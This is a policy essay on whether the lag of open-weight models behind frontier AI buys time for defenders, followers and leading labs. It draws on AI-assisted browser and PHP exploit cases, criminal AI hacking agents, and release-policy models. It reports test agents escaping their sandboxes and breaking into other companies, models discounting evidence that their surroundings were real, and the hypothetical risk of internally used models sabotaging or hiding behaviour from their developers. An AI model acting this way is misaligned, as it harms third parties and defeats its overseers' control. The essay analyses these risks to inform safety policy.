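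By October an open-weight model could do similar work. On October 29, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes that were public but not yet shipped into one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The researchers told the model which version of the browser to attack and let it read the public code changes made since that version came out. GLM-5.3 picked out the security fixes, chose flaws it could combine, and built an attack that could read any file on a computer whose user visited a malicious web page. Each release took 12 to 48 hours, according to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT.

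The attack worked on all six releases that came out between September 17 and October 26, but the six successes were not entirely separate. Firefox runs each web page inside a sandbox, so an attacker who takes over a page needs a second flaw to get out. GLM-5.3 rediscovered the same unpublished flaw each time, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 159.0 on October 27 after Epoch AI reported it. The experiment doesn't show that GLM-5.3 could find another way out. But finding an unpublished flaw is usually harder than working back from a fix, so in that respect the result is more worrying than the headline suggests.

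Epoch AI's researchers also tried the method on Chrome and failed after spending about $100,000. In Anthropic's tests, researchers gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, one of them in Chrome, and it built an exploit from them for $20.40. The model worked for eight hours and needed 20 minutes of human attention. The two tests differed in other ways, but the results suggest that much of the difficulty is in working out which flaws to use, in which case defenders gain time by revealing less about them.

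Mozilla is trying to do that. It already keeps some of the tests that accompany a fix private until the update ships, because a test can reveal how to trigger the flaw. On October 29 it said it would also stagger some fixes, so that there are fewer times when fixes to both the page-handling code and the sandbox are visible but not yet widely installed, according to Thomas, in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps*. Although Mozilla is well staffed and was already working closely with Anthropic, it announced this plan more than four months after Anthropic had demonstrated the danger and two months after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, which ended the preparation time.

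### The emergency PHP fixes

An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. In October 2026, researchers working with AI found a set of critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, in parts of its code that were more than ten years old. A single researcher did in a week what would normally have taken a specialist team months, according to The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities*. A cloud company detected an attempt to exploit the flaws on October 17, four days before the PHP project released its fixes.

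The discovery was a success for defenders, since researchers reported the flaws and the project fixed them. Website owners then had to install the update. According to an industry report cited by The Costa Rica News, organisations take a median of 43 days to finish installing patches, up from 32, while attackers now typically exploit a flaw within about seven days. At the median pace, half of the organisations running PHP would still have been unprotected on December 3.

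That is probably too pessimistic for an emergency, because hosting companies can update thousands of sites at once and this one got a lot of publicity. No one seems to have published a count of how many sites had installed the PHP fix after a week or a month, so the case is much better evidence of how fast the project responded than of how fast the patch spread.

Attackers also did less with the flaws than many people feared. Hundreds of supposed exploits posted online didn't work, though security staff had to check each one, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). By October 26 attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. But PHP websites may have been lucky, and the flaws of one language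 can't show what would happen if attackers had a reliable exploit on the first day.

### Warnings from the test break-outs

Several American models broke into real systems during tests between July and September 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face using exposed credentials and software flaws. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the break-in, accusing it of inadequate safeguards and of misleading the public about safety, according to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks*. OpenAI rejected the accusations and said it had strengthened its security and published technical and independent reports on the incident.

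Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, by Anthropic, explains that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

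These disclosures are useful to developers with less capable models. A Chinese lab doesn't need a model as strong as OpenAI's to check whether its own test machines can reach the internet, and the check takes little effort. The labs also had a reason to hurry, since Kimi K3 had got out of a UK AISI test environment.

Chinese officials reacted quickly, at least on paper. The internet regulator's warning, version 3.0 of the national safety framework and the draft export controls all appeared between September 1 and mid-October, and all dealt with sandbox escapes. The timing suggests that the American incidents had some influence, but officials may have started on the framework before July.

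The developers' known changes deal mostly with misuse. Alibaba tightened security around its closed Qwen4-Max after the incidents, and Moonshot and Tencent reduced the hacking ability of their new open models. Reducing that ability also helps a little with containment, because a less skilled agent is less likely to break into somebody's network by accident. But no Chinese developer seems to have said publicly how it now seals off its tests. Some may have done so privately, and some may have had incidents that they didn't disclose. Chinese regulators clearly noticed the warnings, but the public record can't show whether the engineers who run the tests acted on them.

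### Recorded misuse of downloaded models

The clearest case of criminals using privately run models came to light in November, when Google's threat researchers found an exposed server running a system called exploit_agent. The system compared web applications before and after a fix, looked for the flaw, wrote an exploit and launched it without human approval. The server held data stolen from victims, and the operator seemed mainly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. As of September, Google had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026).

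The system used several models, some hosted by AI companies and others running on the operator's own computers. The local models were almost certainly open-weight, since the operator must have had their weights. But Google didn't name them, so it isn't clear whether they were Chinese or American, or whether they did the difficult work or only routine jobs.

Many recent accounts of AI hacking mention "open-source" tools, which are easy to confuse with open-weight models. On November 13 the FBI warned that attackers had used one such tool, ARTEX, against banks, hospitals, government bodies and other organisations since at least August. ARTEX is software that directs a model through the steps of an attack. Such software can also use a closed model, so the FBI's warning isn't evidence that anyone misused open weights.

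Where investigators have named the model, it has often been a closed American one. One China-linked espionage group tried to build an automated hacking system with Google's Gemini before Google disabled the accounts and other assets involved. Another used Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's Codex to write exploits and phishing messages. Criminals also steal access to hosted models. The worst cases cost victims $1 million before anyone stopped them, according to Help Net Security. Criminal marketplaces sell such access for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens and also offer models with safeguards removed, according to IT-Administrator's *Google warnt*.

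Criminals steal access to closed models, even though they can download open ones for free, because the best closed models are more capable and running a large open model takes expensive hardware. Google's researchers list the cost of computing among the main barriers for attackers.

The evidence against particular Chinese models is weaker. A consultant at the security firm GuidePoint told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums have discussed how easy it is to jailbreak GLM-5.2 (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). These discussions are evidence of interest, but not of an attack. In November, Bessent went further and claimed that people were using dangerous Chinese models in cyberattacks. He may have had intelligence to support this, but nobody appears to have publicly linked a named Chinese open-weight model to a specific attack. The same seems to be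 true of American open-weight models such as gpt-oss.

Statistics on attacks are also inconclusive. Google counted 22 attacks on previously unknown flaws in August 2026, compared with a monthly average of 8 in 2025. But Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights only on August 28, so downloaded copies can't explain much of that rise.

The few confirmed cases are only weak evidence that misuse is rare. Google can see when somebody abuses Gemini and can close the account, but Z.ai can't see what people do with GLM-5.3 on their own machines. Investigators learned about exploit_agent only because its operator had left the server open to the internet.

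## Does a lag of months make safety work less urgent?

People who find the capability lag reassuring often call it a buffer, but they use the word for three different claims:

- **Preparation time for defenders**, before anyone can download a model that makes an attack easier.
- **Warning time for followers**, who can learn from trouble with the leading models.
- **Slack for the leader**, a company or country that can slow down to make its models safer without losing its place.

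Each claim depends on different people using the time, so one can be true while the others are false.

### The follower's argument

The Chinese experts who spoke to Webster think a country that follows closely can see trouble ahead and swerve. Their argument needs five premises:

1. Danger appears first in American models.
2. The Americans disclose it.
3. Time remains before a Chinese developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model.
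4. Remedies for the American models also work for the Chinese ones.
5. Somebody in China has the authority and the will to act.

There is good theoretical reason to expect dangerous AI abilities to appear in America first. Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper as chips and algorithms improve. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Following *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), it distinguishes two effects of this trend. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance. The performance effect lets the biggest spenders, who are American, reach new levels, so they usually encounter new abilities first, including dangerous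 ones.

But some dangerous abilities don't need huge amounts of computing. Pilz and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and took about a thousandth as much computing to train as OpenAI's GPT-3. China may also have strong models that it hasn't released, as Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, told Axios. A more serious objection is that some dangers may come from openness itself. If thousands of people alter and combine downloaded models and produce a new kind of harm, it will probably appear first with a Chinese model, because Chinese labs publish most of the strongest open models, and studying closed American models would not reveal it in advance.

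According to CFR's *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models, It's About Compute*, disclosure worked fairly well after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, since both companies spoke about it publicly. An incident is hard to hide when the victim is another company. But if a model deceives its own developer inside the lab, there may be no outside victim to report it, and the developer may not notice. California's later lawsuit against OpenAI could also make companies more reluctant to volunteer details.

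Followers have less time to respond than the lag suggests, because they can't react until somebody notices the danger and reports it. Leaders can also misjudge how far ahead they are. The Washington Times (2025) reported that OpenAI had told senior US officials it was four to six months ahead of its competitors, an estimate that DeepSeek's progress called into question. If someone invents a technique that makes existing models much better at hacking, it could work on weights that people have already downloaded, leaving no warning time.

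Any lab can easily copy some remedies, such as disconnecting its test machines from the internet or running a published test. But American companies protect their strongest models largely with filters, monitoring and account bans, which don't apply to copies that people download and run themselves. A Chinese developer could filter its training data instead, but only before or during training. If the warning comes when a model is nearly finished, the developer must choose between expensive retraining, a weaker safeguard and not publishing the weights.

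Webster has no doubt that Beijing has the authority to stop a release, and notes that Xi ended his July speech by calling for better measures against loss of control. It is less certain that officials would use that authority. The Carnegie Endowment found that experts who seem genuinely worried about catastrophic risks had gained standing in China, but that safety remained secondary to economic growth. China Media Project is more sceptical and wants outsiders to judge China's promises against the safety failures China has left unresolved. Chinese regulation has also mostly applied to services, partly because few people can run a trillion-parameter model at home, as The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* explains. That reasoning is sensible for harm to ordinary chatbot users, but it doesn't cover a criminal group that rents servers to run a model.

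The argument requires all five premises to be true. If each had an 80% chance of being true, an invented figure, and the chances were independent, the chance that all five were true would be only about 33%. The premises aren't really independent, because a spectacular accident would be both easier to disclose and more likely to make officials act. The argument is therefore most convincing for visible accidents that stop short of catastrophe.

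### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the gap between leading and widely available models an "adaptation buffer". She means a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it.

Toner argues that a rule about the frontier can concentrate on the few most expensive systems at any time, while a rule about a fixed ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, has to cover more and more people as that ability gets cheaper. She thinks trying to permanently prevent such an ability from spreading would be invasive and ineffective. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* makes a similar comparison with nuclear weapons. Controlling them took a treaty, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even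 military confrontation. It was feasible partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, whereas copying a file of weights requires no scarce material.

Toner would use the buffer for large public projects. Governments could prepare for cyberattacks by helping power and water companies rework their security and by planning how to recover from a major attack. They could prepare for biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment and improving disease monitoring. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers these ideas as a sketch.

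*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts such measures by where they interrupt the harm. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. For instance, a company facing criminals who use AI to write phishing emails could hide its employees' contact details, train staff to spot false messages, and put misleading documents on its servers so that thieves can't rely on what they steal. These measures work whichever model the criminals use, even if somebody has removed its refusals.

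The main weakness of this argument is that society may not adapt in time. Bernardi and colleagues point out that it took decades to act on smoking after people widely understood the harm. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was months away. Toner accepts that a buffer may be too short, or the necessary changes too difficult, and doesn't think having one is a reason to relax.

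Restricting a model can also hinder defenders. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) points out that a state agency or rich criminal group may steal a restricted model, distil it or find a foreign substitute, while a small security team can't. If attackers get substitutes faster than defenders do, the restriction gives attackers an advantage. One open-source security researcher told Axios that he uses frontier models to see which abilities are coming, and worries that restricting them will leave defenders less able to anticipate attacks.

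Immediate release may still not be the best policy, because amateurs who have no substitute may gain the most from it. Commey compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, giving selected defenders a head start before publication in 31.3%, keeping the model under the developer's control in 18.3%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These shares change a lot with the range of assumptions, so they are not probabilities. But a head start wasn't always the best policy, even though Commey's analysis was built to include its benefits.

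### A worked example

Suppose that open-weight models are five months behind, that people need two months after a leading model's release to notice a danger, and that repairs then take six months. All three numbers are invented. Repairs begin in month two, somebody publishes equally capable weights in month five, and the repairs finish in month eight. Systems are exposed for three months:

months exposed = months to notice + months to repair − months of lag

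A result of zero or less means that the repairs finish in time. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Months exposed |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| The lag is ten months | None, with two to spare |
| People notice the danger on the day of release | 1 |
| Repairs take three months | None |
| Testers see the danger a month before release | None |

Noticing an ability a month sooner gives defenders as much extra time as lengthening the lag by a month, and testers have more control over how soon they notice. Toner therefore wants better forecasts as well as limited delays to open releases. In her account, a buffer begins once people can clearly foresee an ability, which may be before any model has it. Defenders can also reduce the harm by choosing what to repair first. In month five they would be halfway through the work, so it would matter a great deal whether they had started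 with hospitals or with online games.

The same five-month lag is more useful to a lab that is behind than to a defender such as a hospital, because the lab can postpone its own release and the hospital can't. If a Chinese lab learns of the danger in month two and needs four months to add a safeguard, it can publish in month six instead of month five. The delay achieves much less, however, if a competitor publishes an equally capable model in month five.

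In practice repair times vary, and some attackers get the ability before the weights are public. Commey gives a formula for the chance that defenders finish before either event:

chance = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the average number of repairs defenders would complete per year, λ is the yearly rate at which attackers find substitutes, and τ is the length of the window in years. The formula assumes that the time to complete a repair and the time to find a substitute are both random, with a constant chance of finishing at any moment. If repairs take six months on average (μ = 2) and attackers need just over a year (λ = 0.95, Commey's illustrative value), a five-month window gives defenders a 48% chance. If defenders take two months to notice the danger, the chance falls to about 30%.

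A longer window doesn't help much if the defenders are slow. In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months. A one-year window then succeeds 11% of the time, and an unlimited one would also succeed about 11% of the time.

The example also covers only one danger. If leading models bring a new danger every four months, open-weight models will bring the same dangers five months later, also four months apart. A team that needs six months for each set of repairs would fall another two months behind with every new danger, because a constant lag delays every deadline equally and adds no time between them.

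### Can the leader spend its lead?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in April 2025 that democracies could "spend" part of a clear lead on safety. He meant mainly interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which might let developers detect a dangerous tendency that the model hides in conversation. He thought a lead of one or two years could determine whether those methods were ready in time. If the US and China reached very powerful AI at the same time, he expected competition to make any slowdown essentially impossible.

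Anthropic's *2028* (2026) goes further and calls for policies that would secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. It argues that a close race would push companies to release models with less testing and make governments reluctant to regulate them, and that safety talks with China would go best if the lead were large. Anthropic would benefit commercially from the tighter chip controls it recommends, so its argument warrants some caution. But even if the argument is right, the present lag isn't reassuring, because Anthropic puts it at "at least several months", well below the lead it wants.

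A lead also helps safety only if someone gives up part of it by slowing down. In a footnote to the same essay, Amodei doubts that even companies within democracies could do this, because AI is so valuable, though he thinks truly compelling evidence of danger might just make it possible. An American lab that is a year ahead of China may be only weeks ahead of another American lab, and it would lose customers at home if it paused.

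Anthropic's policy shows how hard such a promise is to keep. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the company used to commit to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Some of the company's commitments now apply only when it is confident that its relevant competitors are doing the same. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who pushed for the change, adds that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if others didn't make similar ones.

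This is good evidence that close competition weakens promises to slow down, but much weaker evidence that a large lead over China would restore them, because the policy is about all frontier developers, including American ones.

It is also unclear whether the US could keep a large lead. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says the gap between the two countries' best models shrank from an estimated 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening export controls. Anthropic replies that Chinese labs kept up by exploiting loopholes and distilling American models. Both could be right, because the gap might have shrunk faster without the controls.

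The need for slack depends on how much time and resources a safety measure takes. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety measures wouldn't make the US lose its lead. That seems right for ordinary tests, which use a tiny share of a large developer's computing power, so a small lead isn't a reasonable excuse for skipping them. The argument about slack matters mainly for more demanding measures, such as stopping development for several months.

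Using the lead to pause can also give defenders less time to prepare for a new model's abilities, and followers less warning. If the leader pauses for three months of a five-month lead while followers keep working, they will be only two months behind when its next model appears. Pilz and colleagues also recognise that the gap could narrow if frontier developers put safety ahead of capability. A leader can preserve some of the defenders' preparation time by giving them early access to a finished model while it holds back the general release, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

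### Cyber misuse, biological misuse and loss of control

The case for the lag as a useful buffer is strongest for hacking, because patches work against any attacker's model and defenders with a better model can look for flaws before a weaker one finds them. The UK AI Security Institute concludes that the lag gives cyber defenders only a short window to act. Events in 2026 support this, since defenders fixed many flaws before GLM-5.3's weights came out but left others open. Trailing developers could use the early warning too. At least one leading developer has used part of its lead to reduce risk. Anthropic gave up some sales by restricting Mythos Preview, though it spent those months mainly on securing other people's software, not on making the model itself safer.

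The lag is much less useful to defenders against biological misuse, because there is no equivalent of a software update that protects most people within weeks. Vaccines, disease monitoring and stockpiles usually take years to build, so a few extra months make little difference unless the work is already under way. Pilz and colleagues also warn that even if defenders have a very capable protein model, it might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model.

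The lag in biology may differ from the lag in hacking, and the UK institute says its cyber results don't support conclusions about other abilities. Toner thought the biological buffer had already begun when she wrote her essay. OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices make known biological threats.

Delaying an open release may still do more good in biology than in hacking, because the main worry in biology is a novice with no other source of expert help. In Commey's terms, such a person has almost no chance of finding a substitute for the model, so publishing the weights gives them nearly all of its benefit. Filtering training data is also a suitable remedy for followers. Slack would help only if the leader used the time to develop lasting protections or help governments prepare.

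Loss of control fits the three claims worst, because the harm may begin before any release. In its policy, Anthropic expects the risk of sabotage to apply first to systems that AI companies use heavily inside their own labs. Such a system might influence how the company trains its successors, or tamper with the evidence that staff use to judge whether those successors are safe. A lag measured from public release dates gives nobody time to prepare for that. Toner leaves loss of control out of her argument because, she writes, people have long experience of criminals using new tools but none of machines more capable than themselves.

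The follower's argument also fails in the worst cases, because it relies on the leader having a visible accident that everyone survives. A model that hides its behaviour may give no warning. If an American lab lost control of a very powerful system, being five months behind would not protect China. A less capable model can also cause a serious accident if its developer gives it too much access. Chinese labs therefore need good containment now, whatever happens in America.

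Extra time would be most valuable to the leader for improving methods of understanding and controlling models, which are still immature. The leader might need many years. In April 2025 Amodei expected interpretability to reliably diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, but thought extremely powerful AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027. A lead of one or two years would cover only part of that gap, and five months would cover very little.

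Adaptation could help with a slower kind of loss of control, described by Bernardi and colleagues, in which companies and governments gradually hand important decisions to AI because it seems more efficient. Regulators could limit automation in sensitive jobs, require human approval for certain decisions and audit the results. They would have time to learn from early mistakes, and it would make little difference whether those mistakes involved open or closed models.

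### What can wait

A lab behind the frontier can reasonably postpone some safety research. If a leading lab is comparing three ways to stop agents from leaving a test environment, a smaller lab can wait for the results and copy the best one. It can also avoid spending money on dangers that turn out not to exist at its models' level of capability. Ai2, whose Olmo models are far from the frontier, has little reason to repeat every expensive test that OpenAI runs. Waiting is riskier for Moonshot, which has been only two or three months behind on general tests. Moonshot also needs safeguards that still work after its models are downloaded, and it can't copy those from closed American models.

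The lag is no reason to leave a proven safeguard out of the next release if it takes few resources to apply. A developer also can't put off deciding what test result would make it withhold the weights, because it needs that decision before the test.

Defenders can wait for a specific warning only if they can finish their work in the months left after somebody notices the danger. In the worked example they have three months. A software company that can write, test and distribute a patch in six weeks could wait. A hospital that needs a year to replace its old computers would have to begin at least seven months before the leading model came out, and a country that needs five years to build vaccine factories would have to begin more than four and a half years before.
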